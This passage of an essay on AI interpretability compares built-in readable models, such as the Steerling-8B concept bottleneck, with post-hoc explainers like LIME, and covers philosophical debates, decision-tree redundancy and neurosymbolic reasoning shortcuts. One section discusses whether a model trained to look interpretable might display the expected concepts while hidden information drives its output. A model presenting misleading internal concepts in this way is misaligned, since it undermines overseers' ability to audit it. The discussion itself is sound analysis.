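| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
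| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues describe the model as within about 10 percent of its peers, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing. That is fair for the left-hand column, where the other six models average 57.8. Among the models trained to follow instructions, the other five average 45.4 and Steerling-8B scores about a quarter lower. The concept module may not have caused either gap, because the team admits that a poor training schedule damaged the model's general knowledge and that they used too little mathematics and code. For the same reasons, we can't conclude from the scores that the module is harmless. The rival models date from 2023 to early 2025 and are small by the standards of 2026, so nobody yet knows how much this design would lower a leading model's scores.

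How much capability a readable model loses depends heavily on whether it keeps the residual. The December post described a strict design in which every prediction had to go through known or unknown concepts, and reported that its accuracy almost matched that of ordinary models. In the later paper, Madsen and colleagues compared versions with about a billion weights and found that removing the residual sharply reduced capability. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four continuations, the score was about 0.31 without the residual and 0.36 with it. Guessing would give 0.25, so the strict version's gain over guessing was only a little more than half the other's. The team kept the residual. Guide Labs had reported that removing the residual had only a small effect on several tests, but in that experiment the company deleted it from a finished model that had been trained with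 it.

How much is lost by making a model readable depends on the task and on how strict the design is. On tabular data, the evidence favours Rudin, and anyone who deploys an opaque model there should have to show what it gains. For language, Guide Labs claims only a small loss, but its design includes a side channel that lets information bypass the concept bottleneck. Stricter designs, which force everything through concepts or set most weights to zero, have so far lost more. Gao and colleagues hope that models can be both readable and capable, but nearly every kind of design in their survey loses some flexibility or efficiency. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, for example, replace a network's weights with curves that a person can plot, and often do worse than standard networks as they grow.

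### Whether the names say what drives the output

A sceptical forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that Guide Labs trained the model to make its concept scores match the labels. It argues that a model trained to look interpretable may learn to display the right concepts while something else determines what it writes. The post offers no test of this, but the worry is serious.

The simplest form of the objection fails because the concept terms are part of the sum that produces each token's score, so changing one while the others stay fixed changes the score by a known amount. Whether the labels are right is a harder question, because leakage is still possible. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. The name would be misleading even though the concept's contribution to the output would be exact.

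As one of several precautions, they often replaced the model's own concept scores with the correct labels during the main training run, so that the model had less opportunity to encode other information in the scores. They phased this out later in training because no labels are available when the model is in use, so the safeguard was absent for the last stretch, including all of the instruction training.

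Another precaution is to penalize overlap between the known and unknown concepts. The penalty detects only linear relationships, and it doesn't test whether each concept matches its name. The overlap fell from 1.9 to 1.5 during the extra training, then rose to 2.9 after instruction training.

The team also showed annotators lists of words typical of the passages that carried a given label, and asked them to rate how well various names fitted. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, against 3.50 for names that other annotators had written and 2.72 or less for decoys. This is good evidence that the names suit the passages, although the ratings covered only 34 concepts. It doesn't show that the model's internal variable means the same thing as the label. To test that, the team asked a language model to rate how well the tokens each concept promotes most strongly matched its name, and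 the average was about 3.8 out of 5. A "sports" concept that also encoded gender could score well on this test, because its top tokens would still be about sport.

Steering, or pushing the model towards a chosen concept, provides another kind of evidence. Before training the model to respond to steering, the team pushed it towards randomly chosen concepts and had a language model score the results from 0 to 2. The score for the concept's presence rose from 0.03 to 1.07, compared with 0.91 when the concept was described in the prompt, although steering made the text less fluent. About a third of the concepts never became active, however hard the team pushed. After extra training that included practice at responding to steering, the score reached 1.25. These results show that the concept vectors can change what the model writes, but not that a concept caused any output the model produced without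 steering.

The released weights allow a more direct test. A researcher could take passages about sport that differ only in whether the athletes are men or women, and check whether the "sports" score alone is enough to tell them apart. If it is, she could swap the scores between the two versions and see whether the model's pronouns change. Repeating this for a few hundred concepts would show how often a concept's name leaves out something that affects the output.

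## The case for explaining afterwards

A designer who makes a model readable has to choose its rules or named concepts before anyone has asked about its decisions. Some researchers think this is too early, and that explaining is a separate task engineers can do better once the system exists. Other opponents of built-in explanation argue that people should trust a system because it has passed good tests, whether or not anyone can explain it.

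### One decision, several explanations

The rejected applicant and the engineer who maintains the bank's network need different explanations of the same refusal. A loan officer wants to know whether to overrule it, and an auditor wants to know whether postcodes affect decisions across thousands of applications. Even the readable list of three rules answers only some of these questions, and the auditor would still have to count how many people the debt rule excludes in each district. Since someone has to prepare different accounts anyway, a separate explainer could prepare them all. Wick and Thompson reasoned similarly when they proposed reconstructive explanation for expert systems.

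A separate explainer can also improve while the system is in use. If the bank keeps its network and the old applications, it can run next year's explainer on this year's refusals. A concept bottleneck is harder to update, because adding a new concept means retraining part of the model.

Adding the explanation afterwards also lets designers use whatever model predicts best, which matters more for language and images than for the bank's tables of figures.

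People who favor explaining afterwards reject building explanation into a system's structure. They accept a requirement that every system come with some means of explanation, and they need part of that requirement themselves, because nobody can explain a bank's old refusal if the bank has deleted the version of the network that made it.

These are arguments about convenience, however, and a convenient explanation can still be false.

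### Explanations as simplified models

Rudin objects that a simple model misrepresents a complex one whenever the two disagree. The philosopher Will Fleisher answers a general version of this objection, which he sets out roughly as follows:

1. The explaining model computes its answers differently from the original.
2. It does not match the original's answers in every case.
3. A model with both of these faults probably gives little understanding of the original.
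4. Explanations of this kind therefore give little understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, because many good scientific models have both faults. His standard example is the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, which relates the pressure *P*, volume *V*, amount *n* and temperature *T* of a gas through a constant *R*. The theory behind it assumes that molecules take up almost no space and do not attract one another. No gas is like that, but a student who learns the law still understands something true about why a sealed can bursts in a fire. A more accurate equation accounts for the forces between molecules, but it is harder to use, and physicists know when the simple law is good enough.

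A false assumption can help people see a cause. Vampire bats feed blood to other bats that have failed to find a meal. Biologists use a model to explain how this habit could evolve. In the model, bats that share do better in the long run because others share with them in return. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces without sex. These assumptions remove the effects of chance, which would otherwise make the benefit of sharing hard to see.

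Fleisher argues that LIME simplifies a network in a similar way. For the bank's applicant, it would work like this:

1. It makes thousands of altered copies of her application, some with slightly less debt, some with a different postcode, and so on.
2. It gets the network's score for each copy.
3. It fits a simple weighted sum to those scores, and gives the most weight to the copies that most resemble her real application.

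Suppose the sum shows that a postcode in another district would lower her score by 0.35, and each $1,000 less debt would lower it by 0.01. The report leaves out how long she has been in her job because it makes almost no difference. With the different postcode, her score would fall from 0.81 to 0.46, below the limit of 0.5, and she would get the loan. If she paid off all $20,000, she would still score about 0.61, assuming the sum holds that far from her real figures.

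This sum is simpler than what the network calculates, and it could be badly wrong for an applicant with different finances. It is still a truer account than the bank's letter, which gave her debts as the reason. It leaves out minor influences and focuses on small changes to her own application, the ones she is most likely to be able to make. Fleisher thinks simplified models are useful in science for the same reasons.

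He concedes that current methods often pick out different features as the main reason for the same decision, that people can design models that fool some of these methods, and that successful uses may be rare. He claims only that nothing prevents such methods, in principle, from giving real understanding. He also holds that a bank owes a rejected applicant the true reason, so an explanation that names the wrong factor is inadequate, however clear it is.

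In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) tried to separate legitimate simplifications from deceptive ones. She found shortcomings in leading methods for ranking input features, such as LIME, and for describing what would have changed the outcome. She also suggested remedies. Her analysis was qualitative, so it doesn't measure how often the methods mislead people.

The comparison with physics also shows how much testing the bank would have to do. Physicists trust the gas law because they have measured where it fails. The bank could measure where LIME fails, since it can get as many scores from its network as it likes, but the applicant can't tell from a letter whether anyone has done so. Fleisher therefore has a good answer to people who say that explanations made afterwards can never explain anything, but testing still has to show that each method works.

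### How well people explain themselves

Another argument for explaining afterwards is that people do it all the time. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes it as normal for experts to be better at doing something than at explaining it. It asks why people accept this gap in human experts but are suspicious of post-hoc explanations with similar limits.

The best-known evidence for the gap comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which reviews experiments on how well people can report their own mental processes. In one experiment, people who were afraid of snakes looked at slides of snakes and slides of the word "shock", which were followed by an electric shock. They also heard what they believed were their own heartbeats, which sped up for the shock slides but not for the snakes. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people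 who knew that the sounds were not heartbeats. The researchers thought the steady heartbeat had persuaded the first group that they were less afraid. But when they were asked how frightened they were of snakes, their answers showed no such change.

In another experiment, students wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had freely chosen to do so tended to move towards the view they had defended. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion and said it had not changed. A comparison group remembered its earlier opinions without difficulty.

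In Nisbett and Wilson's most famous case, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and favoured the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position when asked why they had chosen it.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people who give reasons for their behaviour often don't observe their own thinking. They rely on general beliefs about what usually causes such behaviour. Their explanations are therefore usually plausible, but they are faithful only when the real cause is noticeable and seems likely.

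This evidence is limited because the experimenters picked influences that people were unlikely to notice, so the results don't show how often a doctor is wrong about her reasons for a diagnosis. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, call the article's legacy mixed, because it was cited constantly but no research programme continued its work. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking case misidentify what introspection is supposed to reveal. For example, a shopper might be right that she chose a pair because it felt softer, but not know that its position made it feel that way.

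### Are machines held to a double standard?

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that if people often can't give their real reasons, it may be unfair to demand them from machines. A loan officer, for example, may favour a well-dressed applicant without realizing it and then give a sensible financial reason. Nobody asks for a record of what went on in the officer's brain. Yet a committee of the British House of Lords said in 2018 that regulators should be able to demand more transparent AI in fields such as law, medicine and finance, even if it was less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues reply that human professionals in those fields don't meet this standard either.

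They want machines to give the kind of reasons people give each other. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term *intentional stance* for explaining behaviour through beliefs and goals instead of inner mechanisms. For example, one might explain that the bank's network treated the applicant as likely to default because of her debts, without mentioning any weights. In a later paper, Zerilli argues that such an explanation is often enough to judge whether a decision was justified, as long as it matches how the system behaves. He also considers when a deeper explanation is necessary.

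Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to explanation and object only to the idea that an explanation should expose a system's inner workings. They can therefore accept a requirement to build explanation in, but they don't think a readable structure should be the standard.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces their argument to two premises and disputes them. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.

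The premise that machines are at least as transparent as people is plausible in some ways. An auditor can give a network the same loan application a thousand times, changing only the postcode, whereas a loan officer would remember the earlier versions. But people can answer follow-up questions, and they usually share enough background with the questioner for the two to understand each other.

The other premise is weaker, because people don't rely on explanations alone to hold each other to account. A lawyer can cross-examine a witness, a higher court can overturn a judge's ruling, and a doctor can lose her licence. Committees and juries limit the damage one person's prejudice can do. But if every branch of a bank uses the same network, it repeats the same mistake everywhere, and no one can punish it. Some person or company has to answer for what the network does, and needs to know enough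 about it to do so.

A human weakness is also a poor reason to accept the same weakness in a machine. If loan officers reject applicants for looking scruffy and then cite low income as the reason, the bank should try to stop them rather than install a network that rejects applicants for their postcodes and gives the same false reason. The charge of a double standard is more convincing against someone who rejects an accurate but opaque system and then leaves the decision to a less accurate person whose reasoning is just as hard to inspect.

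### Testing instead of explaining

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, drew a more radical conclusion from the comparison with people. He told *Wired* in 2018 that it would be a disaster if regulators insisted on explanations of how AI systems work. People can't explain most of what they do, he said, and someone who has to explain a hiring decision makes up a story. He wanted regulators to judge systems by their performance, with experiments that test whether a system is biased or kills fewer people than a human would. Supporters of separate explainers can agree with him that regulators shouldn't require built-in explanation.

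The philosopher Alex John London made a more detailed case in 2019, based on medicine. He was responding partly to Swartout's demand that a medical program justify its advice as a human expert would. London thinks this demand suits bridge building, where engineers understand the relevant causes well enough to explain why a design will hold. Doctors often lack that understanding. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilize mood for decades without being sure why it works.

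Convincing explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred to treat breast cancer by removing as much of the breast as possible, because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this belief was wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. The trial had to stop early because more of them developed cancer and died than in the comparison group.

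London concludes that using a less accurate system can lead to deaths, so doctors should not prefer one just because they can understand how it works. He would limit each system to the specific tasks it has been tested on. Developers should test it on data from different settings and compare it with standard care in trials before hospitals adopt it, and hospitals should keep checking it afterwards.

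London also disagrees with the usual lesson of the pneumonia project. The link between asthma and a lower risk of death is wrong if a hospital wants to know how ill patients would be without treatment, but correct if it wants to know who is likely to die despite standard treatment. He thinks the case shows that hospitals must match a model to the question it was trained to answer. A readable model might even make misuse more likely, because doctors could mistake its patterns for causes.

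This is a good account of what went wrong, but a readable model is still valuable. The researchers noticed the problem because they could read a rule about asthma. A test on more patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed that the prediction was accurate, but would not have revealed the danger of using it to send patients home.

### When is a system reliable enough to trust?

A program's good record may be due to luck. Suppose two programs that calculate chemotherapy doses have each given fifty correct doses, one because its method is sound and the other because it happened to receive only easy cases. The program with the sound method is more likely to get the next dose right, but we can't tell from their records which one that is.

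Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, address this with a theory called *computational reliabilism*. It holds that people are justified in believing a program's results if the program is a reliable process, even if nobody can follow its steps. They take over four kinds of evidence for reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

- Developers compare the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
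- They check whether a result depends on some arbitrary feature of the model.
- They look at how well the program and the methods behind it have worked in the past.
- Experts in the subject judge the program and its results.

Durán and Jongsma are also sceptical of explainers. If a second program explains the first, a user needs some reason to believe the second one, which may be just as opaque. This objection counts against the other group of opponents, who favour separate explainers, but less against Rudin, because a list of three rules needs no second program. But users can test an explainer without understanding how it works. If LIME reports that the postcode mattered, the bank can change the postcode and see whether the result changes.

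Durán and Jongsma's theory covers what to believe, and they say it doesn't settle what to do. Suppose a reliable program warns that a premature baby is likely to develop a dangerous infection. One doctor might give antibiotics at once, while another might wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the program and are trying to be safe, so its reliability is no reason to prefer one choice over the other. Durán and Jongsma want doctors to discuss such choices with patients and to remain part of the decision. They accept that insight into a program's workings can add to the evidence that it is reliable, but they don't want trust to depend on that insight, so they reject the demand for a readable structure.

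Neither London nor Durán and Jongsma argue against explanations that are built in because the system uses them. If two agents make fewer mistakes because they correct each other by exchanging reasons, tests of their performance would count in favour of the exchange.

### Changed conditions and single cases

Tests show how a system performs under the conditions of the test. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a program that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. Some patients live near a toxic factory, and the program correctly learns to treat doubtful scans from their postcode as serious. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the program still gives the same warnings, so patients have operations they don't need. The error is hard to notice because a surgeon can't find out whether a tumour would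 have caused harm once it has been removed.

Véliz and colleagues think only a randomized trial would reveal this. London also asks for trials and repeated checks, so the example is partly an argument for more testing. But a hospital can't run a new trial every month, so it needs some way to know when one is due. A doctor who knew that the program used postcodes could have raised the question as soon as the factory closed.

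They also say the comparison with aspirin is imperfect, because the way aspirin works stays the same, whereas many programs change as they receive new data. People also decide how a program works, and their choices can include value judgements. A program that recommends chemotherapy may give more weight to a longer life than to freedom from pain, and a patient who would choose differently can't see this.

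Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, reply that their list of evidence can be extended, for example with measures of how uncertain a program is about each result. They also expect doctors to understand the data that goes into a program and judge whether its output is reasonable. They do not discuss the factory. Doctors may also fail to catch mistakes because, as Véliz and colleagues mention, people tend to trust automated advice too much.

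Testing is least helpful to someone who wants to challenge one decision. Suppose a program is right about 960 of every 1,000 patients. That is a good reason for a hospital to use it, but a patient who thinks it is wrong about her learns only that such mistakes are uncommon. To challenge the result, she needs to know which facts led to it, or at least which facts would justify it.

Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that people can contest decisions better if a system helps them understand why its decision is correct than if it reveals how it reached the decision. A bank that refused an applicant would then have to show that the refusal was right, given her finances. If it couldn't, she would have grounds to appeal without knowing anything about how the system works. This is close to what Swartout called justification, and it too is explanation built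 in by requirement. Such a justification would not protect her if the bank could always find a respectable reason for a refusal that really depended on her postcode. An auditor would still have to look for that pattern across many applications.

How much explanation a system needs may therefore depend on how much it decides alone. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously in medicine, but not an equally good case against every medical system that lacks explanations.

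## Whether symbolic systems are easier to understand

Much of the case for symbolic methods depends on people being able to follow a symbolic program. The handbag program had five rules, and most readers could follow it. Suppose a court used a version with 4,000 rules. It might apply twelve of them to one theft, and a lawyer could check those line by line. To understand the whole program, she would have to read every rule, which would take about 67 hours at a minute each, and she would still not know how the rules affect one another. Platzer, who thinks highly of symbolic methods, says only that people can interpret their parts in principle, not necessarily at the scale a task requires.

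Early programs learned decision trees for chess endgames. Ai and colleagues report that chess experts had trouble understanding these trees because they were so complex.

In a system of 4,000 rules, it is hard for an expert to predict which verdicts will change when she edits one rule, because any of the other 3,999 might depend on it. Size is much less of a problem for explaining a single case, since a defendant needs only the twelve rules that applied to hers.

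The number of rules is also a poor measure of difficulty. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) quotes a complaint from 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models easier to understand, and cites later evidence that experts don't always prefer shorter rules. Muggleton and colleagues gave short programs about family relations to 78 students who had taken a course in the logic language Prolog. Only 32 recognized the four-line program for "ancestor", which refers to itself by defining an ancestor as a parent or a parent of an ancestor. But 54 recognized "great-grandparent", although one version of that program had eight rules. Students who recognized "ancestor" answered 5.8 of 7 questions correctly on average, against 3.1 for those who gave it a wrong name. Familiar names such as "mother" also made the programs easier than labels such as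 "q2".

### When learned rules helped and when they harmed

In a further experiment, Muggleton and colleagues tested whether a program could teach people something they couldn't work out alone. They disguised the grandparent relation as a problem in an invented chemistry. Metagol, an inductive logic programming system, learned four rules for it from examples. The participants were 43 students with a good background in logic and Prolog.

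Half of the students, 22 in all, first tried to find the rules from the same examples. Thirteen wrote down an answer, and one was right. The 21 who had not found the right rules then answered questions about new cases and averaged 1.76 out of 7. After they read Metagol's rules, their average on a similar test rose to 5.24. The remaining students, who saw the rules without trying to find them first, averaged 4.33, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

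The trial is good evidence that people can use a learned rule they could not have discovered themselves. It is weaker evidence for symbolic methods in particular, because nobody in the trial received any other kind of explanation. The result also may not extend to people such as loan applicants, because the students could read Prolog and few loan applicants can.

Ai and colleagues then looked for cases where learned rules do harm. Their participants played the Island Game, a disguised form of noughts and crosses in which a player wins by holding all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. Three trials with the ordinary game had found no consistent effect, partly because many adults already played it well, so the researchers disguised it.

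The study recruited 90 people online and analysed results from 58 with middling scores before training, 29 in each group. Both groups practised on nine positions and learned which of two moves was correct. One group also received the learned rules, in words and pictures. These rules refer to a "pair", meaning two of the three places needed for a win, with the third empty. Everyone then chose moves in 15 new positions without help.

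| Position | What the learned rule recommends | Effect of seeing the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Winnable in one move | Make the winning move | None observed |
| Winnable in two | Leave yourself two pairs and your opponent none | Better play (*p* = 0.028) |
| Winnable in three | Make one pair, so that your opponent's reply leaves you a win in two | Worse play (*p* = 0.005) |

The *p*-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the rules had no effect.

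Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call a cognitive window. A rule helps only if people can learn all of it and applying it takes less mental work than solving the problem directly. The rule for winning in one move saves no work, because a player still has to look for the winning move. The rule for winning in three has seven clauses once a reader spells out everything it refers to. Ai and colleagues estimate that the online group could learn about two clauses and a small group of students about four, based on what participants wrote about their strategies. People who were shown the long rule seem to have learned only part of it, which was worse than relying on their own judgement.

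The window fits the results, but its limits come from the same experiment they explain, so it needs a new test. The players also had to remember the rule, whereas a lawyer can consult the statute as she works. Even so, seven clauses is very short compared with a working legal or medical program. Anyone who claims that a symbolic explanation helps people should have to show this for rules as long as the ones those people will see.

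### Explanations that mention too much

The bank's first applicant had missed no payments, and the rule trace of her refusal lists that fact before her debts. But the bank would have refused her whether or not she had missed a payment, because her debts were above 40 percent of her income.

A *sufficient reason* leaves such facts out. It is a set of facts about a case that fixes the output whatever the other facts are, but would not do so if any fact in the set were removed. Formally, suppose a model κ gives input *v* the output *c*. A set *S* of features is sufficient if κ(*x*) = *c* for every input *x* that agrees with *v* on *S*. It is a sufficient reason in the strict sense if no smaller set inside *S* is also sufficient.

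Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, use this idea to question the reputation of decision trees, which many researchers treat as the model case of readable machine learning. Their main example is the formula

(*x*₁ and *x*₂) or (*x*₃ and *x*₄)

Suppose a bank lends if an applicant has a steady job and savings, or if she has a guarantor and the guarantor owns a home. Standard learning programs turn this into a tree with seven paths:

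| Job (*x*₁) | Savings (*x*₂) | Guarantor (*x*₃) | Guarantor's home (*x*₄) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | – | – | lend |
| yes | no | yes | yes | lend |
| yes | no | yes | no | refuse |
| yes | no | no | – | refuse |
| no | – | yes | yes | lend |
| no | – | yes | no | refuse |
| no | – | no | – | refuse |

A bank's decision tree approves a loan for an applicant who has a job, no savings, and a guarantor who owns a home. Her path through the tree tests all four facts, so an explanation read off the tree would give all four as reasons for the loan. She might conclude that having no savings helped.

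A program finds the sufficient reason by trying to drop each fact in turn and checking whether any path to "refuse" becomes possible. All four paths to "refuse" require either that there is no guarantor or that the guarantor has no home. The program can therefore drop the job and the savings but has to keep both facts about the guarantor, so two of the path's four facts suffice. With ten such pairs of facts, a path could test twenty facts when two still suffice.

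Even a better learning program can't always keep a decision tree's path from including unnecessary conditions. If an alarm sounds when any of ten sensors trips, a tree has to check the sensors in some order. When only the last one checked has tripped, the path lists all ten, although that sensor alone explains the alarm.

In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022), the same three researchers measured how often paths in decision trees contain unnecessary facts. In published trees from programs designed to find the smallest accurate tree, between 55 and 75 percent of the paths did. On some paths, 60 percent of the facts were unnecessary. One of the trees predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. For a 20-year-old with two prior offences, it also tests for juvenile crimes, although age and prior offences already determine the prediction.

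Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not be called interpretable, if that means giving short explanations. But a path is still a faithful record of what the program checked, and a reader may want that record when she is looking for a fault. Their method can also shorten a tree's explanations in negligible time. A sufficient reason can also mislead a reader. If the applicant had savings as well, either pair of facts would be sufficient, and she could not tell from a letter citing only her guarantor that she hadn't needed one.

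The same question is much harder to answer for a neural network. According to *FAME* (2026), finding a sufficient reason is tractable for some kinds of model but computationally hard for neural networks and for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. A person can read each tree in a forest, so when a model's parts are readable, finding which facts mattered can still be hard, even for a computer.

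For a network, the program has to call a *verifier*, software that tries to prove that no change to certain inputs can alter the output. It calls the verifier repeatedly as it works through the inputs, and the time for each call can grow exponentially with the size of the network. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports that the exact method is difficult to scale beyond networks with tens of nonlinear units. The method's guarantee usually covers only limited changes, such as altering a pixel's brightness by up to a quarter of the full range.

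On larger networks the verifier often runs out of time before it can decide whether a pixel matters, and the standard method then has to include that pixel in the explanation even if it is irrelevant. For one picture of a handwritten digit and a network with about 230,000 nonlinear units, the explanation covered so much of the image that it was not very informative. The faster method that De Palma and colleagues propose separates undecided pixels from those it has shown can change the answer. It works on networks with hundreds of thousands of units, which is progress, but leading language models are still far larger.

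The comparison favours symbolic models, or at least single decision trees, even though their redundancy was expected to count against them. A tree's explanation is longer than it needs to be, but a computer can shorten it immediately.

### Right answers from wrongly named concepts

A neurosymbolic system can fail in a way that no amount of trimming would reveal. Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits and a symbolic program adds them. The developers label each training pair with its correct sum but don't label the individual digits. Every training pair is either a 2 and a 3 (sum 5) or a 2 and a 4 (sum 6).

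The network could learn to read the digits correctly, but it could also learn to read every 2 as a 3, every 3 as a 2 and every 4 as a 3. The program would then compute 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6, which are the right sums for 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Six readings, including the correct one, give the right sums, one for each value from 0 to 5 that the network might assign to the 2, and training does not favour the correct one.

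Researchers call the five wrong readings *reasoning shortcuts*. The addition is valid and the trace is easy to follow, but the trace reports digits that are not in the pictures. The error becomes visible when the system is given a 3 and a 4 and answers 5. A shortcut can replace a concept's meaning altogether, whereas leakage, the problem with concept bottlenecks, adds hidden information to the concept.

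*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Teso and colleagues, 2023) describes a more dangerous case. A self-driving car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights can confuse the two and still stop every time. If an engineer then uses the same system in an ambulance and adds a rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may mistake pedestrians for red lights and drive at them. This weakens one of the best arguments for symbolic methods, that an expert can predict the effect of editing a rule, because the expert can do so only if the concepts in the rule mean what their names suggest.

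How common shortcuts are depends on the rules, the training data, the training objective and the design of the network. In the digit example, adding pictures of two 2s with the sum 4 would leave only the correct reading. If the data includes every pair of digits and the network processes each picture separately, no shortcut of this kind is possible. But if the network processes both pictures together, shortcuts are possible again, because it can label a 2 and a 3 as a 0 and a 5. Developers can also label some of the concepts directly, though this takes extra work. Marconato and colleagues tried several remedies and concluded that shortcuts are difficult to deal with. In 2024 Bortolotti and colleagues released rsbench, a set of tests for shortcuts, and reported that learning good concepts was far from solved for both neurosymbolic and purely neural models. Researchers built the tasks in these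 tests to allow shortcuts, so the results don't show how common shortcuts are in systems in ordinary use.

### Knowledge that somebody has to write down

Developers could avoid shortcuts by doing without the neural network, but then people would have to supply all the knowledge. Builders of expert systems called this problem the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Turning a specialist's knowledge into rules took long interviews, and the rules needed revising whenever practice changed.

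Everyday knowledge is even harder to formalize. In Platzer's example, a program with the rule that birds fly concludes that a bird called Tweety can fly, which is wrong if Tweety is a penguin. Someone can add an exception for penguins, but that exception fails if this penguin has a jet pack. Platzer calls it nearly infeasible to formalize all the knowledge that common sense requires. Even a program that had all this knowledge might be too slow to reason with it.

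Symbolic programs have worked best where people can state the rules completely. They have beaten the world chess champion, checked computer hardware and found faults in the design of a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. On their own, they have not been able to recognize what is in a photograph or hold an open-ended conversation.

Learning rules from data reduces the work of writing them, although people still have to supply the background knowledge. Language models can also draft rules, but an expert has to check the draft, as ChatGPT's mistake over Italian law showed. That is a modest amount of work for a bank's loan policy, but for images and speech there may be no set of rules that anyone could check. If designers use a neural network to recognize them instead, it may rely on shortcuts.

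Success in a formal field does not always produce understanding. Mathematicians have a machine-checked proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. The proof relies on a computer to check hundreds of arrangements of regions. A reader can be certain of the theorem and still have little idea why four colours are enough.

### Symbols as an interface for people

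In *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), Sun accepts that symbolic methods are losing ground inside AI systems but predicts that people will need them more than ever. Sun starts from the observation that every model leaves out part of reality, and argues that explicit symbolic reasoning compensates for what is left out. Early computers could store only very simplified models, so they needed a lot of reasoning. Foundation models, the large networks behind current AI products, keep much more of the detail and so need less reasoning.

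Sun illustrates this with a traffic light. A human driver can't track every vehicle at a junction, so the light reduces the situation to red, yellow or green. Self-driving cars that observe the junction in detail and exchange information could decide directly whether it is safe to go. They would not need the light, but pedestrians, traffic engineers and city regulators still would. Sun expects people to keep using symbols to state requirements, check behaviour and receive explanations.

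Sun's account of why symbols are losing ground is only partly convincing. Chess is a counterexample, because a program can represent a position perfectly and still have to search many moves ahead to play well. A richer model of the board would not remove the need to reason about the consequences of each move. Sun also does not measure how the need for reasoning falls as models improve.

Sun's argument also conflicts with Omicini's claim that machines need a shared symbolic form among themselves. The cars at Sun's junction exchange information, but he doesn't say in what form. If one company trained all of them together, they could perhaps send each other lists of learned numbers that no person could read. Different makers would have to agree on what the numbers mean before their cars could do this. An agreed message giving a vehicle's position, speed and intended turn is already largely symbolic,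 since each field has a fixed meaning.

Sun's own principle supports Omicini here. A car can't send its entire model of the street to every neighbour several times a second, so it has to select and simplify, and the receiver has to reason from an incomplete message. When Beaumont and colleagues' Car A signals to Car B that it is braking for a pedestrian, it reduces a large amount of sensor data to a few terms. So machines may need symbols to communicate with each other even if they compute without any. It is less clear how strict the notation has to be, because language models from different companies can already exchange ordinary sentences.

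Sun adds that an explanation need not reproduce the system's internal computation, as long as it helps people understand, predict and trust what the system does. The symbolic interface is then a post-hoc explanation, and it lacks the advantages that symbolic methods have when the rules compute the answer.

### A fair comparison

Existing trials mostly compare rules with no rules, or one rule format with another. Muggleton and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people answered questions more accurately and faster with decision tables than with the other formats tested, so even the layout can matter. To find out whether symbolic systems are easier to understand, researchers would have to compare them with other systems that do the same job equally well. The bank's loan decisions would be a suitable task, because a rule list and a network can probably reach similar accuracy on them.

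The researchers could assign loan officers at random to four groups. The first would work with a rule list that makes the decisions, the second with a network and a surrogate rule list, and the third with the same network and LIME's scores for each input. The fourth would see only past applications and the decisions on them. Every officer would predict the system's decisions on new applications, say which decisions a proposed change would alter, and look for a fault that the researchers had planted, such as a concept called "unsteady income" that actually tracks postcodes. The researchers would then subtract the fourth group's scores from each other group's to measure how much each explanation helped or harmed, as Ai and colleagues did.

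The trial would have to be repeated with lists of five, fifty and five hundred rules, with officers working both from the rules on their desks and from memory. If officers predicted decisions equally well with the surrogate and the real rule list, but found the planted fault only with the real one, the advantage would come from the structure of the system rather than from symbols alone. If officers did better with both kinds of rule list than with LIME's scores at five rules, but worse at fifty, symbolic explanations would be worth having only for systems, or parts of systems, that people can keep very small.

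## Whether an explanation made afterwards can be true to the model

A loan officer could understand every line of a surrogate rule list and still miss a fault planted in the model, because the list might leave it out. Critics of post-hoc explanation think the whole approach carries this risk. Gao and colleagues call the problem a fidelity gap, because explainers such as LIME approximate the model and so describe something slightly different from what it computes. Rudin's objection to surrogates is a strict version of the same claim. How much the gap matters depends on the question the explainer is used to answer and whether anyone can measure its errors.

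### Fitting a simple model around one case

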